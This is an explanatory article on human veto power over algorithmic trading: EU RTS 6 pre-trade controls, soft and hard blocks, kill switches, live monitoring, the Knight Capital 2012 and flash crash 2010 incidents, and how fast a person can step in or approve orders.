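# Human Veto over Automated Trading and the Accountability of the Person Who Holds It

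## What does it mean for a person to hold a veto over automated trading?

Automated trading is the use of computer programs, called trading algorithms, to decide at least one feature of an order in a financial market, such as its timing, price or size. Professional trading without these programs is now the exception, according to the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates market supervision across the European Union.

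Many firms still give a person a veto over automated trading, which is the power to prevent or end a trading program's actions. That person may refuse a trade the program proposes, halt a program that is already trading, or limit what it may do. The veto holder is often the last person between the program and the market, and so an obvious person to question when a trade goes wrong. How much the veto holder can prevent depends first on the stage of an order at which they can intervene.

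### From the signal to the exchange

Suppose a fund's program finds a pattern in prices overnight that it treats as a reason to trade (a signal), and works out that the fund should buy 200,000 shares in a carmaker. A program that picks what to buy or sell is called an investment decision algorithm in the European Commission's Delegated Regulation of 19 July 2016, known in the industry as RTS 6, which sets out how EU firms must run their trading algorithms. The fund manager looks at the proposal and approves it.

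The instruction to buy all 200,000 shares is the parent order. Sending it to the exchange whole would reveal a large buyer and probably push the price up, so a trader gives it to a different program, an order execution algorithm. This program splits the parent order into child orders of, say, 500 shares and sends them out over the day, choosing the time and price of each. Every child order must pass pre-trade controls, automatic checks on its price and size, before it reaches the exchange. There it trades with a seller's order or waits. If it waits too long, the program may change its price or cancel it and try elsewhere.

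The 400 child orders here resulted from two human decisions. The manager approved the purchase, and the trader chose the execution algorithm and started it. Nobody considered the child orders individually, and doing so would not have helped much, because each order can look ordinary even when the slicing is faulty. For example, an algorithm caught in a loop could keep sending 500-share orders long after it had bought the 200,000 shares. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply size and value limits to the parent order as well as to the child orders, and to check the running total of the child orders against the parent.

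### Four levels of human involvement

The usual vocabulary for the human part in all this speaks of a "loop". The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the worldwide body of securities regulators, gave its version in a toolkit for supervising artificial intelligence in capital markets. It covers everything from older machine learning models to AI systems that act on their own, as the press release carried in Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026) explains. Supervisors are to ask whether a human would notice a problem and fix it before it did harm. A legal bulletin on Mondaq sets out the toolkit's four levels, to which the trading examples here are additions:

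- Human in control: the system cannot act on its own output, and a person uses that output or ignores it. A program ranks fifty shares by expected return. A trader reads the ranking, then decides what to buy and types in the order.
- Human in the loop: the system acts only if a person approves. The fund's program prepares the order for 200,000 shares and holds it until the manager clicks to accept.
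- Human on the loop: the system acts unless a person disapproves. The execution algorithm works through its child orders while a trader watches a screen and can pause it.
- Human out of the loop: the system acts without human involvement. A high-frequency program posts and withdraws quotes far faster than anyone could read them.

High-frequency trading is the clearest case of the last level because its legal definition includes the absence of human intervention. The entry for *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* in the FCA Handbook, the rulebook of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, describes a system that determines orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders".

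The words "individual trades or orders" matter because the same program can sit at different levels for different decisions. In the high-frequency program, a human is out of the loop for each quote, but on the loop for the strategy if someone at the firm watches it as a whole and can switch it off. The carmaker order had a human in the loop for the parent order and on the loop for the child orders. A firm that tells its supervisor it keeps "a human in the loop" therefore conveys little unless it also specifies the step.

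### Three forms of veto, and what silence does

A person can veto automated trading by refusing an order before it leaves the firm, interrupting a running strategy, or setting limits in advance. In practice, these methods differ most in what happens when the person does nothing.

When the default is refusal, the system holds an order until the fund manager approves it. If the manager is at lunch, the fund buys no shares in the carmaker. This default protects best against unwanted trades, but if the order was meant to sell a position that is losing money, the losses continue while the system waits for an answer.

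With interruption, by contrast, the program keeps trading until somebody objects. Silence counts as approval whether the trader has studied the screen and is content, has misread it, or has left the room, and the order log alone will look the same in each case. Interruption also comes only after the program has started trading. The emergency function that RTS 6 requires, commonly called a kill switch, cancels orders that have not yet traded. If the trader stops the carmaker order just before child order 273, and every earlier child order has been filled, the fund already owns 136,000 shares.

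Setting limits is a veto given in advance over a whole class of orders. Before deploying an algorithm, a firm under RTS 6 must set limits on the number of instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of trading venues it uses. Trading within those limits continues unless someone intervenes, and the control stops an order that would exceed them even when nobody is present. This is the only form of veto that can act as fast as the algorithm trades. However, the person who chose the limits did so without seeing the day's market, and limits that are too generous will let a bad order through.

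Firms can also combine these forms by treating a person's silence as consent up to a set limit and requiring active consent after that. For example, RTS 6 requires a throttle that counts a strategy's repeated executions. After a preset number, the system disables itself until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

### Authority, ability and responsibility

Holding a veto can mean at least three things, and a person can easily have one without the others. Authority to stop means that the firm's rules allow this person to halt the trading and colleagues have to accept the decision. Ability to stop means that the person has the information, the tool and enough time to do it. Responsibility for not stopping means that the person has a duty to step in, and others may rightly blame them if they let a bad trade run.

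The European rules deal with each of these separately. On authority, RTS 6 requires that risk and compliance staff have enough standing to challenge the people who run the algorithms. In ESMA's view, the head of a trading desk is not independent of the desk's own traders, and an IT department lacks the powers to challenge a trader. On ability, a firm must be able to cancel any or all of its untraded orders immediately, and its monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event. Where a firm rents its algorithms from an outside company, ESMA wants the contract to let the firm suspend trading without the supplier's consent. On responsibility, RTS 6 requires the staff who monitor trading in real time to respond to problems promptly and take remedial action where necessary.

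A person who has the authority, ability and responsibility to stop automated trading holds a real veto. These are often split between different people. An engineer with access to the servers may be able to stop a strategy but not have permission to do so. A compliance officer may have the right to object but no direct way to stop trading. RTS 6 lets a firm either give compliance staff direct access to the kill switch or keep them in contact with someone who has it, so some compliance officers can exercise a veto only by contacting that person.

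A trader may be responsible for watching an algorithm without being able to stop it in time, because it can do its damage before the alert appears. Wagner's (2019) title, *Liable, but Not in Control*, describes this troubling position. IOSCO passages quoted by Mondaq warn that human overseers may rely too heavily on an AI system and may be unable to oversee some of its processes adequately. Supervisors should examine whether the overseer has the capability and knowledge the task needs, and whether there is enough accountability for the oversight. Accountability is much easier for a firm to strengthen than capability and knowledge, since it takes only a change to a job description.

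### Who is the last human decision maker?

The last human decision maker is the last person who can stop an order before it reaches the market. Someone who cannot stop the order does not qualify, whatever their rank and even if their job title includes the word "oversight".

For the carmaker order, the last human decision maker changes during the day. The first child order left moments after the trader started the execution algorithm, so the last person to decide on it was the trader, not the manager who approved the purchase. For a child order sent an hour later, it is whoever was watching and could still have halted the program in time, perhaps the trader or a risk officer. If nobody could have reacted in time, it is whoever made the most recent decision that could have kept the order from the market. With a high-frequency program, this may be the decision to switch it on that morning or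 to change its limits the week before. The decision to deploy the program comes earlier still, and under RTS 6 a person designated by senior management must authorise it.

Official records do not settle the question. A firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order it has sent, and it must report who or what executed each transaction. When a person and an algorithm were both involved in the execution, the British version of the reporting rule, *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for execution of a transaction* in the FCA Handbook, has the firm determine which was "primarily responsible", using criteria it set beforehand. Two firms with identical desks could therefore report differently, one naming the trader and the other the algorithm.

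Practitioners were unsure even which person to name. In *Investment and Execution Decision Maker* (2017), a discussion on an industry forum shortly before the rules took effect, Carl Erdly suggested that a head of trading is responsible for every execution by the team, so the role could in theory move up to management. Silvano Stagni read the rules as meaning the person who actually organises the execution. Both readings concern who answers for a trade, but neither identifies who could have stopped it.

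### Does a trader's approval make the trading manual?

Trading in which a person must approve every order may not count as algorithmic trading under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. The FCA Handbook's entry for *algorithmic trading* gives the definition two conditions: a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of orders, and "there is limited or no human intervention". A firm whose trader authorises each order before it goes out can argue that the second condition fails, because nothing would reach the market without the trader. A firm outside the definition does not have to carry out the testing, monitoring and yearly self-assessment that RTS 6 requires. *Insights into UK investment firms' efforts to comply with MiFID II*, an interview study of 19 practitioners, cites earlier commentators who had expected those duties to be expensive.

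ESMA rejected the argument in its February 2026 briefing. It acknowledged that many firms rely on people to control the process, and that some may require a trader to authorise single orders or batches of them. But this approval does not change the fact that a computer set parameters of the order. On ESMA's reading, human intervention takes trading outside the definition only when people determine all of the parameters.

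The briefing is not binding, but the legal text behind it is, and that text supports ESMA's reading. Under *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, part of a supplementary regulation that Better Regulation reproduces in its British version, a system counts as having no or limited human intervention if it makes decisions at any of the stages of initiating, generating, routing or executing orders. It does not matter how much people do at the other stages. The rule is sensible because, according to ESMA, the risk of algorithmic trading lies in the parameters that the computer sets, and the manager who approved 200,000 shares never saw the 400 prices.

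A tool that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition of algorithmic trading, so long as the execution is not algorithmic either. If the same tool fills in the quantity and price and the trader only clicks to send the order, the trading is algorithmic. Macfarlanes, a law firm, warns in its note on the briefing, *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, that even basic automated processing of orders may fall within the rules despite a human sign-off.

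Another law firm, CMS, objects in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that ESMA's statements are too broad, because many firms that invest money have no direct connection to a trading venue. It also finds it unclear how responsibility would work when one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it. These are fair complaints about who has to comply, but human approval still doesn't exempt a firm from having to test its algorithms, monitor them and be able to cancel their orders. RTS 6 makes one exception, only from the testing requirements, for programs that choose investments and leave people to carry out the orders by non-automated means.

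## How is the veto built into the path of an order?

A person's approval is one of several checks on an order on its way to the exchange, with automatic limits before and after it. Once trading has begun, staff watch the results and can suspend the algorithm or cancel unfilled orders. Firms arrange these stages differently and often repeat the same check. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), guidance from a trade association for the futures and options industry, recommends a maximum order size at the trading firm, at its broker and at the exchange. The trading firm's limit reflects how much risk it is willing to take, the broker's reflects what it will allow that customer, and the exchange's protects prices for everybody.

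### Limits inside the algorithm

An algorithm's own limits apply before anyone sees the order. Besides the limits that RTS 6 requires before deployment, FIA recommends checking the market data the algorithm relies on. If a price is too old, or too far from the previous one, the system should block orders based on it and alert the people who support the algorithm. A limit on the day's position should count waiting orders as well as completed trades, since several waiting orders could trade at once. If nobody has set a maximum order size for an instrument, the system should block all orders for it.

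At this stage the trader sees an alert or a rejected order, and if nobody responds, the order stays blocked. Whoever sets the limits holds most of the power. FIA would like staff independent of trading to manage position limits where possible, so that a trader who reaches a limit cannot raise it.

### The soft block

A soft block is a warning that holds an order until the trader overrides it. According to ESMA's 2026 briefing, it uses the same measures as a hard block, such as price, value and volume, but with lower thresholds, so the warning appears as an order approaches the hard block's limit. Soft blocks are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them. The warning should reach both the trader and the staff who monitor trading before the order goes out.

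The trader can release the order alone, and a pop-up that disappears with one click is easy to dismiss. In 2022, a Citigroup trader overrode warnings before a mistaken order reached the market. ESMA recommends that an override require active input, such as retyping the order's details. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a compliance report from the self-regulatory body for US brokers, describes effective practices that go further. Staff follow written steps when an order triggers a soft block and record why they released it, and a supervisor separately reviews whether the reasons were good. If that review takes place after the trade, it cannot stop a bad order, but the record still requires the trader to think of a reason.

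Firms may let a trading desk or an individual trader set the soft limits. ESMA prefers to involve risk and compliance staff. If a firm leaves the limits to traders, ESMA expects it to train them. Repeated soft blocks should prompt the monitoring staff to look for unusual trading.

### The person's confirmation

If a human is in the loop, the system shows them the trade at this point and waits. RTS 6 does not prescribe this step for ordinary orders, so firms have to design it themselves, and even small design choices affect how effective the veto is.

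The screen should make errors in a trade easy to see. "Sell 1,000,000" looks much like "sell 100,000", but $50 million is harder to mistake for $5 million, especially beside the fund's holding and the usual daily volume in the share. Showing the portfolio manager's original instruction, taken from a separate record, also helps. If every figure on the screen comes from the program that made the mistake, the figures will match and the person will have nothing to check them against.

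A proposal can also go out of date. Suppose the program calculates a sale at 10:00, when the share trades at $50, and the trader approves it at 10:20, when the price is $46. By then, the program might no longer propose that sale. A firm can let proposals expire after a few minutes, or as soon as the price moves by more than, say, 1%. When prices move fast, the price rule is safer, but it may withdraw proposals before anyone has finished reading them.

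If the time for approval runs out, the system can cancel the order or release it. The human stays in the loop only if the system cancels, because releasing an order without approval puts the human on the loop, whatever the firm calls the arrangement. Cancelling is usually safer for a purchase than for a sale meant to cut a loss. A similar choice arises when a firm loses its connection to an exchange. The exchange can automatically cancel the firm's waiting orders, but FIA wants this service to be optional because cancelling can add to the firm's risk. For approvals, a compromise is to pass an unanswered proposal to a second person before it lapses.

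Some firms may want two people to agree to every trade. This gives each of them a veto but slows approval. The arrangement helps most when the second person checks the order against different information. Otherwise, each may rely on the other to have checked it. A firm could require the second approval only for orders above a certain value.

The last choice is what to log. FIA's *Guide to the Development and Operation of Automated Trading Systems* (2015) lists what exchange audit trails contain, including the time, an operator ID, whether the order was manual or automated, the reason for a rejection, and the origin of a cancellation that nobody requested. The operator ID may belong to a head trader responsible for several traders or systems, so it does not always identify who clicked. The listed items also don't show what that person knew, so the firm's own log has to record the screen as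 the person saw it, the warnings, the times of the proposal and the answer, and whether the answer came from a person or a timeout.

### The hard block and the five pre-trade controls

After the confirmation, the order meets limits that the trader cannot override. Prices and positions can change while the person decides, and the person may have approved a mistake, so a check before the confirmation is not enough. Article 15 of RTS 6 requires five pre-trade controls, which ESMA expects firms to build as hard blocks:

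- Price collars block or cancel orders outside a set price range. If a share trades at $50 and the collar is 3%, an order to sell at $5 goes nowhere. Collars must differ between instruments, and must work over a period of time as well as on single orders.
- Maximum order values limit the money involved. An order for $50 million fails a limit of $25 million.
- Maximum order volumes limit the number of shares or contracts. They catch huge orders in very cheap shares, whose value may look ordinary.
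- Maximum message limits cap how many instructions to submit, change or cancel orders a firm can send.
- Repeated automated execution throttles switch off a strategy that has run too many times.

Cancellations are messages too, so a message limit could block them and leave a malfunctioning algorithm's orders in the market. FIA therefore advises that a message throttle should never reject a cancellation.

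A firm may leave out one of the five controls if it is irrelevant to the trading or another control already does its job, but the firm has to justify this in its annual self-assessment. The firm sets its own thresholds, but ESMA expects a documented method based on data, regular tests, and a count of how often each control is triggered, which the firm should use when it revises the limits. Firms should also allow for the risks of trading signals from more advanced AI.

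Under the briefing, traders may not override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm has first thoroughly reviewed the limit behind it. Any change to the limit should involve risk management and compliance. Traders also may not avoid the block by splitting the order into smaller ones. ESMA does not count a control as a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can release the order. It wants the limits written into the algorithm's code where possible.

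The firm can still send a blocked order. Article 15 allows this for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, but the order stays blocked unless the risk management function verifies it and a designated individual authorises it. That individual may then replace the trader as the last human decision maker.

The weak point may be unclear responsibility for the limits. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All had adequate pre-trade controls, and many ran them on an internal server, so that an order in breach could not leave the firm. In some cases, however, ownership of the controls was poorly defined and undocumented, which also leaves it unclear who may relax a limit.

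### Checks at the broker and the exchange

An order sent through a broker is also checked against the broker's limits. Some clients use a broker's direct electronic access, which lets them send orders to an exchange under the broker's trading code. ESMA expects the broker to apply its own controls to these orders and to keep sole authority over the settings, so the client's trader sees the rejection but cannot change the limit.

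The exchange then checks the order's size and price, and holds or rejects orders priced too far from the market. FIA cautions exchanges against overly restrictive size limits, since the limits apply to every participant. An order can therefore pass the exchange's checks and still be disastrous for the fund that placed it, which supports ESMA's view that firms should not rely solely on the venue's controls.

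Exchanges can also interrupt trading altogether. A short pause stops trading for a few seconds when prices move too far too fast, and a circuit breaker typically stops it for minutes after a larger move. Some pauses let participants cancel orders, which gives a person time to withdraw a mistake. A rejected order stays out of the market if nobody at the firm acts, but a pause ends by itself, and a faulty algorithm may still be running when trading resumes.

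### Live monitoring

Once orders have reached the market, people can only interrupt trading. Article 16 of RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor all its algorithmic trading in real time while it is sending orders. The trader in charge of the algorithm must do this, and so must either the risk management function or an independent risk control function. An outside company can do the independent monitoring if it does not answer to the trader and can challenge the trader when necessary.

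These people depend heavily on alerts, including a compulsory one when an algorithm triggers an exchange's circuit breaker. RTS 6 requires the system to issue alerts within five seconds but sets no fixed deadline for staff, who must respond "in a timely manner".

If nobody responds, the algorithm keeps trading unless another control stops it. RTS 6 therefore requires a firm's monitoring staff to be reachable by regulators and exchanges at all times. Firms must also test their contact procedures, including those for outside trading hours.

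Monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing, because a faulty system may misreport its own trades. FIA recommends comparing the firm's records with a drop copy, a report of the firm's trades that the exchange produces as close to real time as possible. In November 2026, the FCA warned wholesale banks about failures that had led to undetected monitoring gaps and unintended trading positions (Jakubowski, 2026, *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks*).

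### Suspension and the kill switch

Staff who see a problem can often suspend one algorithm and leave the rest of the firm trading. ESMA describes responses as narrow as stopping an algorithm in one instrument, in one market or for one client. Even this needs planning, because if a strategy buys shares and sells futures to offset the risk, stopping it halfway can leave the firm with only the shares. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions. Firms also need to know who may shut it down, and some of the inventories the FCA reviewed named no one.

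Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a kill switch for emergencies. It must work at any or all of the trading venues the firm is connected to, and on orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients. The article covers only cancellation, whereas the kill switch FIA describes typically also blocks new orders, though it may allow those that reduce risk. If a firm only cancels orders, an algorithm that is still running could replace them moments later.

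FIA suggests that both the trader and the person responsible for risk should be able to operate the firm's switch. Brokers and exchanges can have their own, and a trader should not be able to override a broker's decision to use one. Each switch works only if someone operates it. Where an exchange provides the switch, firms should register the staff who may use it, and the screen should warn them of the consequences.

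FIA treats the kill switch as a last resort that may be redundant where pre-trade controls are adequate at every level. That is optimistic, since it assumes that somebody set all those limits well. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that the Bank was considering more kill switches as a defence against failures of AI in trading.

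An exchange's automatic cancellation of orders after a lost connection is the only emergency measure here that requires no human action. In a major network failure at the firm, it may be the only mechanical way to remove the firm's orders. But if a client trades through a broker's systems and loses its connection to the broker, the broker typically cannot pass the cancellation on automatically, so the client has to contact the broker and ask for it.

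### How the American rule compares

The United States adopted a comparable rule, Rule 15c3-5 (the market access rule), in 2010. It applies to brokers with direct access to a securities exchange or similar venue, and covers their customers' orders as well as their own. *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), which gives the views of Securities and Exchange Commission staff, sets out the main duties. A broker's controls must prevent orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an erroneous price or size, and duplicate orders. Surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

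*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), the release adopting the rule, requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", with limited exceptions, so a customer cannot raise its own credit limit. But FINRA has found brokers that let an exchange set their financial thresholds, left certain order types out of their price checks, or failed to ensure that temporary limits returned to their earlier values.

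The five controls in RTS 6 are compulsory only for algorithmic trading, while the American rule also covers manual orders. Under the American rule, a person can replace the automated check only when the whole trade is manual, as when a floor broker takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand. If any electronic system is involved in the execution, the broker must use automated pre-trade controls. Sending the order and then trying to cancel it does not comply, because the order might trade first.

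In the United States, a broker may raise a credit limit that has blocked orders if the circumstances justify it, provided it follows its supervisory procedures and records the reasons. ESMA is more specific about who must take part in such a change. RTS 6 is also more prescriptive about what happens once trading has started. It requires a kill switch and sets a five-second deadline for alerts, neither of which is in the American rule.

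### A $5 million sale, and the same sale with an extra zero

Suppose a fund owns 1.5 million shares of a company, trading at $50 each. The manager wants to sell 100,000 of them, for $5 million. An execution algorithm will split the sale into child orders of 1,000 shares, worth $50,000 each, and send one every ten seconds. In the faulty version, the program that prepares the order adds a zero and proposes to sell 1,000,000 shares for $50 million. The limits in this example are invented, but each corresponds to a stage above.

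| Stage | Limit or power | $5 million sale | $50 million sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits inside the algorithm | Sell no more than the fund owns | Passes | Passes |
| Soft block | Warn if the parent order exceeds $10 million | No warning | Holds the order and warns the trader |
| Human confirmation | Approve within five minutes, or the proposal lapses | Trader approves | Trader should refuse |
| Hard block | Parent order up to $25 million, child orders up to $100,000, prices within 3% of the market | Passes | Stops the order if the trader has approved it |
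| Exchange controls | Orders up to $1 million, prices within 5% of the market | All 100 child orders pass | No order arrives |
| Live monitoring | Alert when the day's sales reach $10 million | No alert | Nothing to see |
| Suspension | Trader or risk officer can pause the algorithm | Not needed | Not needed |
| Kill switch | Cancel all waiting orders | Not needed | Not needed |

The soft block is the first control to detect the extra zero and warn the trader, but the fund does not need an alert human to prevent this error. If the trader reads the warning and refuses the order, it is not sent. If the trader overrides the warning, the hard block still stops the order, and if the trader is away from the desk, the proposal lapses after five minutes.

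If the firm had applied its size limits only to child orders, which ESMA considers inadequate, each child order would still be worth $50,000 and would pass every check at the firm and the exchange. If each sold immediately for about $50 a share, the monitoring alert would come after 200 orders, when the fund had sold $10 million of shares. If the trader then took a minute to suspend the algorithm, another six orders would go out, bringing the total to $10.3 million, more than double the intended amount. The kill switch could not reverse any of these sales.

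Now suppose the manager wanted to sell only 10,000 shares, for $500,000, and the program added a zero. The order is again ten times too large, but it is identical to the correct $5 million sale and passes every limit in the table. An order to sell $5 million of the wrong company's shares also passes, if the fund owns enough of them. Limits tight enough to stop these orders would also stop much of the fund's normal trading. The trader has to catch these errors, and can do so only by knowing what the manager asked for.

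## Can a person step in fast enough?

The delay before a person can stop a faulty algorithm has four parts. Someone must notice that something is wrong, diagnose it well enough to know which system to stop, decide to stop it, and carry out the stop. The firm's exposure, meaning the value of the unwanted trades it makes in the meantime, is roughly:

exposure = rate of trading × (noticing + diagnosing + deciding + stopping)

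In the faulty $50 million sale described earlier, a trader who took a minute to suspend the algorithm let through another $300,000 of sales. That minute might consist of 20 seconds to notice the fault, 25 to diagnose it, 10 to decide and 5 to press the button. If the algorithm sent ten of its $50,000 orders every second, instead of one every ten seconds, it would sell $30 million in the same minute. Halving the rate of trading reduces exposure as much as halving the response time, and is often easier.

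Just noticing a problem can take far too long. The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010), a letter from a regional branch of the US central bank, repeats a story that the head of the Eurex exchange told at a conference. In 2003, an employee at a US trading firm who had no involvement with algorithms switched one on. The firm was insolvent 16 seconds later, but took 47 minutes to realise it. Noticing sooner would have saved the firm only if someone had completed all four steps within those 16 seconds.

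A late stop can still prevent most of the damage when the order is large and the market needs time to absorb it. The same letter describes a Morgan Stanley trader who in 2007 entered an order for $10.8 billion of shares instead of $10.8 million. The bank cancelled it after $875 million had traded, about 8% of the total.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading volume in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router malfunctioned for 45 minutes and cost it more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's order settling its case against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

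The router took in customers' parent orders and sent child orders to exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to detect when a parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code so that customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

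The first signs came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened. Some orders for early trading set off an error, and an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them. A response at this point would have limited the losses most, because the faulty server had not yet begun its runaway trading.

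At 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million orders, according to the SEC's press release (2013). Knight traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks, averaging about 1,500 trades a second. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

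The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the router ran, but Knight realised it on the positions it was left with. The loss was about 7% of those positions' value.

At the open, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in an account that Knight used for, among other things, trades its systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, and at the morning's average rate the positions would have passed it in under a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its main monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know them already. The tool also lagged in heavy trading, and its figures became inaccurate.

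Diagnosing the fault was much harder. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they had come from. Knight had no supervisory procedures for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team, which searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market.

Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Undoing a recent update is a natural thing to try, but it made matters worse because the old Power Peg code then handled incoming orders on those servers too. The SEC does not say when this happened or how much of the 45 minutes each step took.

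Many trading firms besides Knight have had a runaway algorithm. *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (Chicago Fed, 2012) draws on interviews with more than 30 people in the industry. Of the firms interviewed that traded with their own money, two-thirds had experienced at least one such incident. At one firm, the fix for the first incident introduced the bug that caused the second.

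Forty-five minutes is long enough for a person to react. Knight made its losses worse by looking for the cause before disconnecting the router, and the SEC concluded that technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Suppose that stopping a working router for a few minutes would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business, while each minute spent investigating with the router still running would have cost $10 million if it was faulty. Stopping first would then have been cheaper on average than investigating for even one minute if the chance of a fault was above about 9%. Knight had unexplained positions far over their limit, so the chance was surely higher than that.

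Automatic limits would have needed no such judgment. The Chicago Fed listed several that might have contained the loss, including caps on orders in a given period, on the day's positions and on losses, and a kill switch. Knight already had an automatic shutdown of this kind for certain strategies in one of its trading groups, but not for the router.

### The pauses of 6 May 2010

An automatic pause is meant to give people the time that Knight's staff lacked. Exchanges and trading firms both used pauses in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share indices, already down more than 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and rebounded almost as fast. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators. MarketWatch published an edited version of the report's summary in *SEC, CFTC blame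 algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold $1.9 billion, or about $146 million a minute, very close to the average rate at which Knight later built up its unwanted positions.

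At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that participants could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no orders could be executed. An auction then set the price at which trading resumed. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices soon began to recover.

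A trader might be able to cancel an order in five seconds, but could hardly find out why the market is falling. The pause probably worked because it gave programs and waiting orders time to adjust, which did not require anyone to diagnose the problem. It did not shut down the original seller's algorithm, which continued to sell until about 2:51. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after major news.

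The pauses at individual firms gave people more time, with mixed results. At about 2:45, prices had moved past preset thresholds, so automated systems stopped trading at many firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell shares. Traders and risk managers then had to work out whether the prices were real or came from bad data, how much their firms had gained or lost, and whether the exchanges might later cancel some trades, leaving a firm with only one side of a position. Some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

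Some firms resumed with less generous prices or smaller quantities, and many withdrew completely. Others switched to manual trading, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their traders could keep up with only some of the shares. With so few buyers left, some shares traded for a penny. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 prices, and the exchanges and FINRA later cancelled them.

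Withdrawing may have been prudent for each firm, but it deepened the crisis because many did it at once. Human judgment did help, but it took about 15 minutes. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00, once people had had time to check their data and systems.

A pause also has to cover every place where a share trades. The New York Stock Exchange paused trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, but CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, reported that the shares kept falling as orders went to other venues. Regulators soon introduced a trial pause across all US markets. It stopped trading in a share for five minutes, 60 times as long as the E-Mini pause, if the price had moved 10% in the previous five minutes.

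### Price swings that end before anyone can react

Many price swings end before a person could press a button. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012) found 18,520 rapid swings in share prices between 2006 and 2011. In each, the price moved more than 0.8% in one direction, through at least ten successive changes, in under 1.5 seconds. Two of their examples lasted 25 milliseconds. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate, and in many activities people need at least about one second to notice a signal and physically react. A person overseeing automated trading would also need time to find out what went wrong.

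These swings continued as markets developed. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, applied a similar definition to 100 heavily traded US shares and counted 526 swings in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Of the 2021 swings, 444 were in American Airlines shares on a single day, as investors who had bet against certain shares were forced to buy them back. Without those 444, the 2021 count is still almost twice the 2014 count, though the two samples had only 81 shares in common.

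Henrichs and colleagues think a temporary shortage of waiting orders is a more important cause of these price moves than fast machines. They point out that people as well as programs can cancel orders or send the large order that moves the price. But a person cannot intervene in time whatever the cause, and in most cases the price did not quickly return to its earlier level. A 0.8% move changes the value of a $5 million position by $40,000.

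Even the alerts that RTS 6 requires within five seconds are too slow here. Three 1.5-second swings in a row could end before such an alert appeared. Knight averaged about 7,400 trades and $12 million of unwanted positions every five seconds.

### How many orders can one person approve?

If a person approves each order before it is sent, no one has to rush to stop it afterward, but orders may have to wait for review. A reviewer who needs an average of 40 seconds per order can approve at most 90 an hour. Even if only 80 arrive in an hour, some will have to wait, because orders arrive at uneven intervals and some take longer to check.

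The simplest queueing model assumes that one reviewer takes orders in sequence, with random arrivals and random review times. If the reviewer can handle 90 orders an hour, the average time in minutes from request to answer is 60 ÷ (90 − requests per hour). In the results below, the last column shows a typical price change during the average wait for a $5 million order, assuming the share price typically moves 2% over a 6.5-hour trading day.

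| Requests an hour | Average wait plus review | Requests taking over 5 minutes | Typical price change on $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 minutes | 8% | $7,200 |
| 80 | 6 minutes | 43% | $12,400 |
| 85 | 12 minutes | 66% | $17,500 |

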